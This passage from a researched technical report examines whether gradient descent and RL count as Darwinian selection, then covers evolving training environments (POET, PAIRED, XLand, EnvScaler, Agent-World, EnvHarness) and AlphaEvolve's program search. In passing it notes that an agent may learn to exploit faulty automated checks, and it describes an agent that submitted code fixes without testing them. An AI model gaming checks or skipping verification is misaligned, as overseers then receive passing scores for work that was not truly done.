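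The search sets at most a few hundred numbers, which suits selection well. Its main weakness is that it can overfit the proportions to the problems used for scoring. Comparing it with a random search over the same proportions, with the same number of trials, would show how much evolution contributes.

Model merging is part of current practice. The K2 Team, for example, combined five specialist models. There is much less evidence that leading developers use evolution to choose the merging proportions. Open-source tools such as mergekit include evolutionary search, so independent developers can use it without a large training budget, although the models they start from all gained their abilities through gradient descent.

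## Whether stochastic gradient descent is a form of Darwinian selection

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a random sample of the data at each step, is not evolution under the standard biological definition, although the two share a surprising amount of mathematics. Evolution strategies estimate a gradient from scores alone, so selection and gradient descent can make nearly the same change to a network. Some researchers go further and argue that SGD is itself a kind of evolution.

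### Lewontin's three conditions

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out the standard definition in 1970. A population evolves by natural selection if it meets three conditions:

- **Variation:** its members differ from one another.
- **Heredity:** offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations.
- **Differential reproduction:** different types survive and reproduce at different rates.

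The genetic algorithm that searched for the number with the largest square meets all three conditions, but SGD does not. An ordinary training run adjusts one set of weights, so there is no population whose members could differ. Large runs keep copies of the model on many processors, but those copies are identical. No version of the network produces offspring, so none can leave more than another. The nearest thing to heredity is that each weight keeps most of its value from one step to the next, but this is the same network persisting rather than a parent producing a child.

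SGD also produces changes differently from an evolutionary algorithm. For the network with a single weight of 3 and a squared error of 16, an evolutionary algorithm might make copies with weights of 2.9 and 3.1, measure errors of 17.6 and 14.4, and keep the second copy. Its mutations are blind, meaning that they are no more likely to help than to harm, so it must test the copies to find out which ones improved. SGD uses the slope of the error to move the weight directly to 3.16, without trying a lower value or testing the new one before accepting it. Its randomness comes from the choice of training examples, which affects the error measurement but doesn't create rival networks.

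### Selection without a population

In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) treats Lewontin's definition as one case of a wider process he calls cumulative selection. By his definition, it needs only a single system that varies randomly, has some states that last longer than others, and changes gradually enough that each state lasts about as long as the one before.

His main example is a combination lock with 23 wheels of letters. Finding a particular phrase by trying one random combination per second would take about 10²⁵ years. If each wheel stays fixed once it shows the right letter, the search takes about ten minutes, even though there is only one lock and it never reproduces.

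Arthur counts SGD as cumulative selection because the weights keep changing, change less as the network approaches the best settings, and move in small steps. He accepts that the gradient biases the changes, but argues that selective breeding is also biased and still meets Lewontin's conditions. The comparison is weak because a breeder chooses which animals reproduce and has to wait for useful mutations, whereas the gradient determines the change itself.

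A network can also last without performing well. If the error is the same in every direction around a bad network, the gradient is zero and the network lasts indefinitely. The lock example has a related problem, because its search depends on feedback about which letters are right. This feedback is closer to the separate correction that backpropagation gives each weight than to a single fitness score, so the example shows the value of detailed feedback as much as the value of selection.

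Arthur doesn't count random search as Darwinian selection, because it keeps nothing from one attempt to the next. He also excludes a stack of sieves that sorts beads by size, because it only filters variety that already exists. He says a category covering every process of change would be irrelevant.

### Mutation that imitates gradient descent

A more precise link comes from Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*. They trained a single network by repeating three steps:

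1. Add an independent random number, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, to every weight.
2. If the loss U has not risen, keep the altered network.
3. If the loss has risen by ΔU, keep the altered network with probability e^(−βΔU), and otherwise go back to the old one.

The number β sets how strictly the program rejects harmful mutations. When the mutations are very small, the weights x move according to

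dx/dt = −(βσ²/2) ∇U(x) + random noise.

This is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, plus noise.

A single weight is enough to show why. If the loss has slope g, a small mutation ε changes it by gε. The program keeps every downhill mutation and keeps an uphill one with probability about 1 − βgε. Without rejections, the mutations would average to zero. Rejecting a fraction βgε of uphill mutations of size ε lowers their average movement by βgε². Half of all mutations are uphill and ε² averages σ², so the average movement over all mutations is −βgσ²/2.

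With a slope of 2, σ = 0.1 and β = 1, the weight drifts by −0.01 per trial, and a typical mutation is ten times larger. If the slope stays the same, the drift takes about 100 trials to match the accumulated noise.

Whitelam and colleagues checked the result on small networks that learned to reproduce a sine curve. In the largest, with 7,489 weights, they accepted only mutations that didn't raise the loss. The average of 100 independent runs was almost the same as the network that gradient descent produced. In another test, with a less strict rule for accepting mutations, single runs looked little like gradient descent, but the average of 1,000 runs resembled it.

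Mutation and selection can therefore do what gradient descent does, but more slowly. If the program rejects every mutation that raises the loss, the steps average out to a movement about 0.4σ long, regardless of the number of weights. A single mutation of N weights is about σ√N long. The useful part is about 1/200 of a mutation for 7,489 weights and about 1/80,000 for a billion, whereas backpropagation calculates the gradient's direction in one pass.

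The result shows that one simple form of evolution approximates gradient descent, not that gradient descent is evolution. The separate runs never compete, and Whitelam and colleagues stress that the method doesn't need a population. They add that more complicated schemes, such as those that change a network's structure, don't correspond to simple gradient descent.

### The Price equation and Frank's law

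The Price equation, from 1970, describes how the average value of a trait changes in any population. Variant i has the trait value θᵢ and the relative fitness wᵢ, which is its number of offspring divided by the population average. The change in the average trait is

Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(w Δθ).

The first term is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is positive when variants with high values of the trait leave more offspring. The second is the average difference in the trait between offspring and their parents, weighted by fitness.

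Suppose three equally common variants have trait values of 1, 2 and 3 and relative fitnesses of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The covariance between trait value and fitness is 1/3, so selection raises the average trait value from 2 to 2.33. If every offspring has a value 0.1 higher than its parent's, the second term adds 0.1 and the new average is 2.43. The equation is true by definition, because it only splits a change into two parts.

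Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, builds a much broader claim on it. He rewrites the covariance as a product of two quantities. In the example, fitness rises by 0.5 for each unit of the trait, and the variance of the trait is 2/3, which multiply to 1/3. Natural selection and most learning algorithms, he argues, share the general form

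Δθ = Mf + b + ξ.

| Term | What it does | In natural selection | In gradient training |
|---|---|---|---|
| f, the force | Pushes towards better performance | Slope of fitness against each trait | The gradient |
| M, the metric | Sets how far the force moves each value | Variation among the population's members | The learning rate, or a separate scaling for each weight |
| b, the bias | Adds change that doesn't come directly from the force | Differences between parents and offspring | Momentum, which carries over part of earlier steps |
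| ξ, the noise | Adds random movement | Chance in survival and reproduction | Random choice of training examples |

The law makes it easier to compare algorithms. Plain SGD mainly uses the force, while the popular optimiser Adam adds momentum and a separate scaling for each weight. But Frank fits Bayesian statistics into the same form, along with Kalman filters, which estimate a changing state from noisy measurements. Because the form covers all of these, we can't use it to determine which of them involve selection. Frank himself describes the law as a notational partition of change.

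Taken literally, the Price equation counts against calling SGD selection. A single network has no variation, so the first term, the covariance, is zero. The whole change falls into the second term, which would be there even if every variant were equally fit. Frank avoids this by replacing the population's variance with a learning rate or some other scaling once the population has shrunk to a single point. This is mathematically legitimate, but it removes the population whose differences made the first term a measure of selection.

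### One lineage of an imagined population

Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, criticises Frank's law as "taxonomic rather than generative" because it labels the parts of an algorithm without specifying what evolving population, if any, would behave that way. His derivation starts from asexual organisms with blind mutation and differential survival. He then follows a small cluster of relatives. The cluster's average moves up the slope of log fitness at a speed proportional to the variation within the cluster, so that variation acts as the learning rate.

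Mutation makes the cluster more varied every generation, and the formula works only while the cluster is small. Grimmer therefore keeps narrowing his attention to a randomly chosen part of it. The average of that part differs by chance from the average of the whole, so a faithful simulation has to include noise. Its variance must be

μ² − (new learning rate − old learning rate),

where μ² is the variance that mutation adds in each generation. If μ² is 0.001 and the learning rate falls from 0.010 to 0.008, the noise must have a variance of 0.003. With this noise and sufficiently small steps, SGD is a valid simulation of one lineage. The random choice of training examples corresponds to an environment that changes from one generation to the next.

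This argument is stronger than Frank's because it derives the update from a Darwinian process. However, ordinary training doesn't add the required noise, and Adam fits only after Grimmer changes how its momentum works. Even when the match is exact, the computer calculates a gradient and moves one point, without producing or testing the rest of the population that the point represents.

Grimmer's example of a maze shows that this can make a practical difference. All positions in the corridors have the same fitness, the walls are deadly, and the exit leads to a region of higher fitness. A real population spreads along the corridors through mutation until some descendants get out. Gradient descent without added noise never moves from the middle of a corridor, because the gradient there is zero.

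### Policy gradients and the replicator equation

RL has an exact link to a standard model of selection, but only for one version of the algorithm. The replicator equation describes how the shares of competing types change in a population:

dπₐ/dt = πₐ(rₐ − r̄).

Here πₐ is the share of type a, rₐ is its fitness, and r̄ is the average fitness. A type's share grows when its fitness is above average. In RL, πₐ can stand for the probability that a model takes action a, and rₐ for the expected reward of that action.

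Suppose the model has one adjustable number θₐ, called a logit, for each action. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by setting πₐ = e^θₐ / Σ_b e^θ_b. The average reward is r̄ = Σ_b π_b r_b, and its slope with respect to one logit is

∂r̄/∂θₐ = πₐ(rₐ − r̄).

*Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the update expression for ordinary policy gradient resembles the replicator equation. But that expression gives the rate of change of an action's *logit*, while the replicator equation gives the rate of change of its *probability*.

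Natural policy gradient closes the gap by measuring the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities. It changes the logits in a direction v that satisfies Fv = ∇r̄. The matrix F, known as the Fisher information matrix, has πₐ − πₐ² on its diagonal and −πₐπ_b everywhere else. Setting v equal to the list of rewards r solves this equation, because

(Fr)ₐ = πₐrₐ − πₐ Σ_b π_b r_b = πₐ(rₐ − r̄).

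Each logit therefore rises at a rate equal to its reward, so dθₐ/dt = rₐ. Under softmax, a probability changes at a rate of πₐ times the difference between its own logit's rate and the average rate across all actions:

dπₐ/dt = πₐ(dθₐ/dt − Σ_b π_b dθ_b/dt) = πₐ(rₐ − r̄).

This is the replicator equation. Ordinary policy gradient instead changes each logit at the rate πₐ(rₐ − r̄), and the extra factor of πₐ slows the change for rare actions. In the following three-action example, the average reward is 0.66.

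| Action | Probability | Reward | Rate of change, natural gradient | Rate of change, ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1.0 | +0.034 | −0.001 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | +0.098 | +0.037 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | −0.132 | −0.036 |

With natural policy gradient, the probability of the best action, A, grows fastest relative to its current value, as the share of the fittest type in a population would. With ordinary policy gradient, A at first becomes slightly less likely, because the logit of the common action, B, rises much faster than A's.

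In practice, the algorithm takes separate steps. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the step for natural policy gradient. It multiplies each probability by e^(ηr), then rescales the results to add up to 1. With η = 1, the first step changes the probabilities in the example to about 0.13, 0.77 and 0.10, and action A overtakes B at the tenth step. A population would change in the same way if individuals of a type with reward r each left e^r offspring on average.

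Some practical algorithms also follow the replicator equation, at least in idealised form. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) finds that its version of PPO does so in the limit of very small steps, with estimated rewards in place of true ones. However, *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) establishes the exact match for the tabular case, in which every action in every situation has its own logit. A language model uses the same weights in every situation, so a change that encourages an action in one can affect many others. The K2 Team's RL subtracts the group's average from each score, as the replicator equation subtracts r̄, but a gradient step on shared weights won't follow the equation exactly.

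The replicator equation also has no mutation. *Manifold Trajectories in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that a share starting at zero stays at zero. Softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, but a behaviour that starts out extremely unlikely may never appear in the attempts that RL samples. This also helps explain why RL depends on pretraining to make success attainable.

### Competition inside a network

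The population that selection acts on may be inside the network. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes the random initial weights as a supply of variation, in which gradient descent strengthens useful patterns and weakens the rest. It also concedes that training has no mechanism for adding new variation to the patterns that survive. That makes the process more like Arthur's stack of sieves than like evolution.

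In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) directly observed a kind of selection. They fine-tuned a model with about a billion weights to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answers correctly when a question has the label A and refuses when it has the label B, while "Bob" does the reverse. After fine-tuning, the model answered as each character about half the time.

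The team then used RL to reward correct answers, but only on questions labelled A. The model learned to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labelled B, although the questions were identical. The original model scored 65%, so RL seems to have switched the model between two existing behaviours rather than taught it a new skill.

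The accuracy results also support this reading. If RL only doubled Alice's share, accuracy on questions with the label A should double. It didn't in the main experiment, where the model always gave its most probable answer when tested, but it did in preliminary tests that sampled answers at random, rising from 30% to 60%. The same general pattern appeared in other models, the largest with 27 billion weights.

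Barzdukas and colleagues also analysed a simplified mixture of fixed policies, in which ordinary gradient training changes only how often the model uses each one. Policies with less than the highest reward die out. If two policies earn the same reward, the one that starts more common increases its lead. The replicator equation would leave their ratio unchanged, so ordinary policy gradient differs from it here too.

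Reward did select between variants in these experiments, but the team had built both, and each was a whole behaviour explicitly identified by name. The proposal about networks in general concerns circuits, groups of connected weights that do a particular job, which the team didn't look for.

To show selection among circuits, researchers would first have to find several circuits early in training that could do the same job. The circuits that reduce the error most should then grow while the others shrink, and disabling the strongest circuit should allow another to replace it. The circuit that prevails should also remain recognisably the same throughout, because backpropagation corrects every weight separately and so might be building a new circuit rather than selecting among existing ones.

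Even this would show only that circuits compete. To meet Lewontin's conditions, they would also have to produce altered copies of themselves elsewhere in the network, and the more successful ones would have to leave more copies.

### What depends on the definition

Two processes can follow the same equation for different reasons. In Bayesian statistics, a researcher multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how well it predicted the data and then rescales the results. Frank shows that this calculation matches the equation for selection, with predictive success in place of fitness, even though hypotheses don't have offspring.

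For someone choosing a training method, how the method works usually matters more than the equation that describes it. An archive needs separate candidates to store, which a single set of weights can't provide. Gradient descent is fast because it uses the gradient to choose its changes.

The broad usage, which counts any process with the same mathematics as Darwinian, is still useful because it lets researchers apply results from one field to another. *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (2023) shows that algorithms based on a population genetics model approximate SGD when the learning rate is low. It uses this link to study flat minima, which are weight settings where small changes hardly raise the loss. A popular hypothesis is that SGD favours flat minima and that they help a network handle new data. The results from population genetics suggest instead that flatness has more to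 do with a network having several redundant ways to recognise the same feature. The broad usage can also help predict which of a model's existing behaviours RL will amplify.

If every optimiser counts as Darwinian, then pretraining is evolution, and evolution is trivially the main route to new capability. Removing evolutionary methods from a developer's pipeline would mean removing training itself, so it would no longer make sense to compare evolutionary methods with gradient training.

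The narrow usage requires a population of altered copies, some of which leave more descendants than others. Population-based training qualifies, even though gradient descent does most of the learning. Evolution strategies are a borderline case because all the altered copies contribute to a single new parent. On this usage, the claim that evolution matters is about particular methods, and an experiment comparing methods on equal budgets could disprove it. Anyone who argues from biology, for example that selection favours selfish AI, also has to show that the system has the variation, copying and inheritance that the biological conclusion relies on.

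## Generating training environments without a fixed end

Training environments can evolve in the narrow sense, because selection can act on them even if the agent learns only by gradient descent. An environment here means a task, the world in which an agent attempts it, and a check that scores the attempt. A generator proposes new environments, often by altering earlier ones. A filter rejects those the agent has already mastered and those it has no chance of solving. The agent trains on the rest, usually by RL, and as it improves, different environments pass the filter.

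A fixed set of tasks becomes less useful as the agent improves. RL like the K2 Team's needs groups of attempts that contain both successes and failures. With eight attempts per task, 99% of groups contain both when the agent's success rate is 50%, but only 34% do when the rate is 95%. Someone then has to supply harder tasks. Clune wanted an algorithm to do this, and made environments the third pillar of his proposal.

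### POET's obstacle courses

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) generates obstacle courses for simulated two-legged robots. It describes each course with a few numbers, such as gap width, stump height and ground roughness. It starts with one flat course and one untrained robot, and pairs each later course with its own robot. Evolution strategies train each robot's controller, a network with fewer than 3,000 weights, on that robot's course.

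The program makes new courses by copying old ones and changing some of their numerical settings, for example by widening the gaps by 0.4 units. It can copy a course once that course's robot scores at least 200, which usually means reaching the end. It then tests a robot on the new course and rejects the course if the score is below 50, which suggests that it is too hard, or above 300, which suggests that it is too easy. The program gives priority to courses unlike the earlier ones and removes the oldest when the list is full.

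An earlier algorithm, minimal criterion coevolution, kept a maze only if an existing agent could solve it. POET also keeps courses that no robot can finish yet, as long as one can get partway through, so difficulty can rise faster.

POET also regularly tries robots on one another's courses. If a robot from a course with stumps does better on a course with gaps than the robot training there, it replaces that robot. Wang and colleagues found these transfers essential, because a skill learned on one course could restart progress on another where training had stalled.

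The researchers then took three difficult courses that POET had created and solved, and used evolution strategies to train new robots directly on each. The best of five runs on each course scored 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, and a course counts as solved at 230. The robots had learned to stop in front of the obstacles, because a fall loses 100 points and standing still loses almost none. A control that built up to the same courses step by step also failed on many of them.

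This is good evidence that an indirect route through many tasks can succeed where a direct one fails. However, the test favoured POET by using courses it had already solved, and the networks were tiny. The follow-up, *Enhanced POET* (2020), acknowledges that the original had trouble balancing creativity and optimisation. POET could also vary only five features of a course, each up to a fixed maximum, so it would eventually have run out of new kinds of challenge.

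### Regret as a measure of difficulty

POET's limits of 50 and 300 were chosen by hand, and another kind of environment would need different ones. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, used a quantity called regret instead:

regret = best achievable score − agent's score

Nobody knows the best achievable score in a newly generated maze, so the PAIRED system trains a second agent and uses its best score over several attempts as an estimate. PAIRED then subtracts the first agent's average score from that estimate. For example, an agent might earn almost 1 point for solving a maze quickly and less for solving it slowly.

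| Maze | Second agent's best score | First agent's average score | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, with the goal in sight | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| A few turns | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Long and winding | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

PAIRED rewards the generator for regret, which is how much better the second agent does than the first. A generator rewarded only for the first agent's failures could wall off the goal, but PAIRED gives no reward for that because the second agent fails too. The generator gets the most reward for the maze with a few turns, which the second agent solves quickly and the first can't solve. It gets less for the long maze because even the second agent solves it slowly. The reward therefore favours the easiest maze that the first agent can't yet solve. Once the first agent learns to solve it, the regret falls and the generator has to build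 something harder.

The estimate depends on the second agent, so a solvable maze that defeats both agents looks no better than an impossible one.

Dennis and colleagues tested their agents on unseen mazes designed by people. PAIRED's agents solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of attempts and another called Maze in 18%. Agents trained with the failure-seeking generator solved them in 10% and 0%, and agents trained with randomly placed walls solved neither. The team's closest stand-in for POET did about as badly in training as random placement, but they describe it as mixing populations of agents and generators without POET's limits on difficulty, so the comparison shows little about POET itself.

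PAIRED generates mazes with a neural network, trained with RL, that places the walls one by one. It doesn't derive new mazes from old ones, so it isn't an evolutionary algorithm in the narrow sense. A program can therefore keep raising the difficulty without evolution.

### XLand and environments written as code

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) applied the same idea to a far larger set of tasks. DeepMind's XLand environment combines a 3D landscape, a game for up to three players, and the behaviour of the other players. XLand builds each player's goal from simple relations such as being near, holding or seeing something. In hide and seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the opponent, and the other's is to stay unseen.

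The generator changed the mix of tasks as a population of agents improved. Scores in different games aren't comparable, so the team put them on a common scale and then tried to raise them across the whole range of games, including the agents' weakest. After each round of training, a new generation of agents learned by imitating its predecessors and then continued with RL. Earlier agents also served as opponents and teammates.

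The final agent earned some reward in every evaluation task that a human could solve. This is a low bar, since the agent only has to satisfy its goal at some point in a two-minute game. The agent also played capture the flag reasonably well, though none of its 700,000 training games were capture the flag. RL on a fixed mix of tasks did not produce such a general agent, and Stooke and colleagues found that adapting the tasks to the agents was particularly important. With about half an hour of further training, the agent improved greatly on new tasks that an agent trained from scratch often failed to learn.

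XLand's program can recombine landscapes and goals, but it can't create new physical laws or new kinds of objects. OMNI-EPIC removes much of this restriction because its language model writes environments as code. The model can add a moving platform or a door even if no programmer has provided a setting for it, and it can also write the test for whether the agent has succeeded. OMNI-EPIC is also closer to evolution than PAIRED is, because later environments can build on those in the archive it uses to reject uninteresting repetitions.

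### Software environments for language models

For language-model agents, an environment is usually a piece of software, such as an online shop's order system. *EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write such systems. A model reads existing collections of tasks, infers what kind of software each task needs, and writes it as a Python program with data, rules and tools. Another model sends the program 100 requests, some deliberately invalid, and a third judges the responses. The pipeline rejects a program if more than 15% of its responses are wrong.

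The pipeline produced 191 environments with an average of 19 tools each. Language models then wrote about 7,000 scenarios, each with starting data, a task and several short functions that check the result. If a task is to cancel an order and issue a refund, an agent that only cancels the order might pass one of two checks and receive a reward of 0.5.

Song and colleagues first trained models to imitate a larger model's attempts in 140 of the environments, then used RL in the other 51. The model with 8 billion weights improved on three existing tests of tool use:

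| Test | Before training | After imitation | After imitation and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, long conversations | 28.9% | 37.0% | 41.9% |
| Tau-Bench | 38.2% | 41.4% | 44.8% |
| ACEBench-Agent | 60.0% | 71.7% | 72.5% |

At least about half of each gain came from imitating the larger model. The environments also helped without imitation, since RL alone raised the BFCL score to 37.6%. At the reported average prices, generating all the environments would cost about $640, not counting rejected programs or training. However, the pipeline generates every environment before training begins, so the learner's progress doesn't affect them.

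*Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) added this feedback. The system searches the web for real data on a topic, builds a database, and writes tools for using it. It produced 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools. To filter out impossible tasks, it has an agent try each task five times and generally requires at least two successes.

After a period of RL, the program writes new test tasks for a sample of environments. A diagnosis model reads the agent's failed attempts, ranks the environments where the agent performs poorly and describes what went wrong. If the agent often fails to update a record after changing a booking, the generator can produce more tasks that require this update. It can also expand the databases of the environments where the agent did poorly, so that the next environments build on the current ones.

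Two rounds of this loop raised the BFCL score of the 14-billion-parameter model, the larger of the two trained, from 52.4% to 54.9% and then 55.8%. Its score on a test of database work rose from 29.5% to 36.3% and then 38.1%. The experiment had no comparison run with the same amount of extra RL on untargeted tasks, so some of the gain may have come from the extra training alone.

The team also varied the number of environments. Average accuracy on four groups of tasks rose from 18.4% with none to 38.5% with all 1,978. Half of the increase came from one group, web search, where accuracy rose from 7% to 47%. Because the 18.4% matches the original model's scores before any training, the increase probably includes what the model learned by imitating 40,000 demonstrations from a ByteDance model before RL began.

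The main results don't support the abstract's claim that the trained models outperform strong proprietary models. On MCP-Mark, a test with realistic software tools, the 14-billion-weight model scored 13.3%, while four proprietary models scored between 33% and 55%.

### Targeted changes to existing environments

*EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) tested targeting more directly. It took environments that people had built and added a layer of code that changes how the agent experiences them. For the household task of putting a clean mug on a desk, the layer might hide the mug in a drawer, shorten the description of the room or block a convenient shortcut. The original check still tests whether the mug is on the desk.

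A language model chooses the changes by studying the agent's successes and failures. It writes a modification, runs the agent again, and revises or rejects the modification if the task is now impossible or still too easy. In one example, an agent submitted software fixes without testing them, so the model modified the environment to reject untested fixes. The agent's attempts there led to a written instruction to run the tests before and after every change.

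Most of the experiments used such written instructions, called skills, and left the model's weights unchanged. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether agents can fix real software faults, each method drew its skills from 300 environments. The agent's success rates were:

| Source of the skills | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No added skills | 47.67% |
| Generated environments, not aimed at the learner | 50.37% |
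| Original environments | 52.13% |
| Modified environments aimed at the learner's weaknesses | 54.79% |

Undirected generation did worse than reusing the human-built environments, so a larger supply of generated tasks isn't necessarily better. Targeted environments led by 2.7 points, which is about as much as repeated runs varied in a related experiment. But they also beat the original environments by 2.7 to 3.7 points for each of four models, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

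The evidence that targeting helps RL is weaker. On household tasks similar to those in training, a model trained in modified environments succeeded 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.4% for one trained in the original environments. On unfamiliar kinds of household task, the model trained in modified environments did slightly worse, at 88.8% compared with 89.6%.

### Learned world models

A world model is a neural network that predicts what an agent will observe after each action, so it can serve as the agent's environment. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, generates 3D worlds from written descriptions and lets a user move through them. Such a model could simulate a flooded warehouse or a mountain road without anyone programming the objects and physics. Robots and other embodied agents could practise in these simulations without the cost and danger of real trials.

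*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes world models by whether they predict images, words or compressed internal states. It describes a trade-off between the reliability of code and the almost unlimited variety of neural generation. A coded shop subtracts one from its stock after every sale, while a language model imitating the shop may give the old stock figure a few steps later, and the agent would then learn from a false result. A convincing picture of a warehouse also doesn't provide a reliable way to check whether a robot has put the right box on the right shelf.

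There is some evidence of this problem in text environments. In tests by Dong and colleagues, an agent with 8 billion weights that had trained in environments simulated by a language model scored 23.9% on BFCL, while Qwen3-8B, an ordinary model of the same size, scored 40.4%. The simulator-trained agent did better on a customer-service test, with 31.8% against 26.2%. Differences between the starting models may explain part of these gaps, and the tests don't show how useful visual worlds like Genie 3's would be for robots. For office software, where exact records matter, code currently looks like the safer choice.

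### How open-ended the systems are

One way to judge a generator's open-endedness is by what it can change. In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) distinguish collecting more attempts at a task, creating more tasks under the same rules, and creating environments with new rules. They count rules as new only if an agent could notice the difference through what it can do or observe. Changing how a shop handles refunds would count, but rewriting its hidden code would not.

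| System | What the program varies | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| POET | Size and number of obstacles | Five obstacle settings, their limits, the scoring rule |
| PAIRED | Positions of the walls, start and goal | The grid, the possible moves, the aim of reaching a goal |
| XLand | Landscapes, games, other players | Physics, kinds of object, the relations used in goals |
| EnvScaler | Data, rules, tools, tasks, checks | The source tasks, the generation procedure, text-only interaction |
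| Agent-World | Databases, tools, tasks, checks | The source topics, the generation and diagnosis procedures |
| EnvHarness | Starting situations, permitted actions, observations | The original tasks and their checks |

POET and PAIRED mostly create new tasks under fixed rules. The newer systems, EnvScaler and Agent-World, also create new rules and tools, so they are more open-ended in what they can produce. But people still design the procedure that turns a topic into an environment and decide what counts as an acceptable result. EnvScaler can't represent the delays and network failures of real software.

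Checks are the hardest part to automate. Agent-World accepts a tool if it passes more than half of its tests, but a language model writes both the tool and the tests. A faulty check can reward the wrong behaviour, and an agent may learn to exploit it. EnvHarness avoids this by keeping checks written by people, but its agents can then practise only variations and combinations of tasks that people have provided. Li and colleagues report that methods for testing correctness are well developed, but that researchers have done much less to measure how diverse, complex and realistic environments are.

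Gains also tend to level off, as they did for DeepMind's agent AdA. EnvScaler's largest improvement came with the first 20 environments, and Agent-World's gains shrank after 500 environments and again in its second round of diagnosis. EnvHarness was still improving at 300 environments, when the two undirected methods had leveled off, but 300 is too few to show that its gains would continue indefinitely. None of these systems has yet shown the endless growth that Clune hoped for, though the environments can still be useful, since ordinary training data has diminishing returns too.

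The transfer results are more encouraging. Song and colleagues split their environments into the half most similar to the BFCL test and the half least similar. Training on either half gave nearly the same improvement, so the model had learned more than the details of particular tools. Agent-World's 8-billion-parameter model improved on software and web-search tests it had not been specifically trained for, without getting worse at mathematics. Transfer to quite different problems was much weaker, and even the larger model solved only 8.5% of the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI-2.

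### What large developers have published

Researchers at large AI companies take generated environments seriously but disagree about how to produce them. *Agent-World*, a paper from Renmin University and ByteDance Seed (the group that developed the Seed 2.0 model), calls scalable realistic environments "critical infrastructure" for general agents. Huang and colleagues, most of whom work at Google Cloud, argue that hand-built environments soon fall behind an improving agent. They also argue that fully generated environments need expensive filtering and still contain errors, so they prefer to modify environments that people have built.

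These papers show that the companies are interested in generated environments, but not how much their flagship models depend on them. The measured gains from RL come from models with at most 14 billion weights, all of which had already learned language and basic tool use through pretraining. These results support using generated environments as one component of RL, especially for office and software agents. Without them, people would have to write more of the tasks, which would be slower and more expensive. The loss in capability would depend on how many good environments the developer could still build or buy, and none of these experiments measures that loss at frontier scale.

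## Evolutionary program search with language models

In evolutionary program search, a language model writes altered versions of a program, an evaluator scores them, and the better versions become the starting points for further changes. The best-known system is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Google says has shortened the training of its Gemini models. Program search is therefore the clearest case so far of an evolutionary method contributing to a frontier model. However, several recent experiments raise doubts about how much evolution contributes to the results.

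### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, a 2023 DeepMind system that evolved short functions for constructing mathematical objects. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes the main differences between the two systems.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it evolves | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
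| Time to evaluate a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many chips in parallel |
| Candidates needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Prompt | Earlier solutions | Earlier solutions, background material and feedback |
| Effect of a stronger language model | None | Better results |

Since AlphaEvolve does better with a stronger language model, some of its advantage over FunSearch comes from pretraining.

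To use AlphaEvolve, someone supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that runs a candidate and returns one or more scores. The white paper illustrates a round with a program that trains an image classifier:

1. The system picks a parent from its database of past programs, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from their code, their scores and some instructions. In the example, the parent's classifier is right 86.2% of the time and an earlier one 79.6%.
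3. A Gemini model writes the changes, each consisting of a passage to find and the text to replace it with. Here it doubles the number of blocks of layers from three to six and switches to an optimiser that also keeps the weights small.
4. The evaluator runs the new program, starting with easy tests so that it can drop bad candidates early.
5. The system stores promising programs in the database with their scores.

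The database combines two older ideas. It keeps several populations, called islands, that evolve mostly apart, and it uses MAP-Elites to keep the best program of each type rather than only the best overall. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of what can define a type. If a 20-line program scores 80 and a 200-line program scores 85, the database can keep both, and the short one may still have better descendants.

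The evolved program often searches for the answer instead of being the answer. To find faster ways to multiply matrices, AlphaEvolve rewrote a gradient-descent optimiser. After 15 successive changes, the optimiser found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. The previous best was 49, from a method published in 1969. Across more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

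### Gains inside Google

Outsiders can't check Google's figures for its own systems because they have no access to its data centres or to Gemini's training code.

AlphaEvolve's most relevant result concerns a kernel, a small program that performs a heavily used operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices by dividing them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the matrix shapes and the chip. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule for choosing the size, using measured running time as the fitness. Novikov and colleagues used half of the matrix shapes for the search and kept the other half for testing. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the rule written by experts, which reduced Gemini's training time by 1%.

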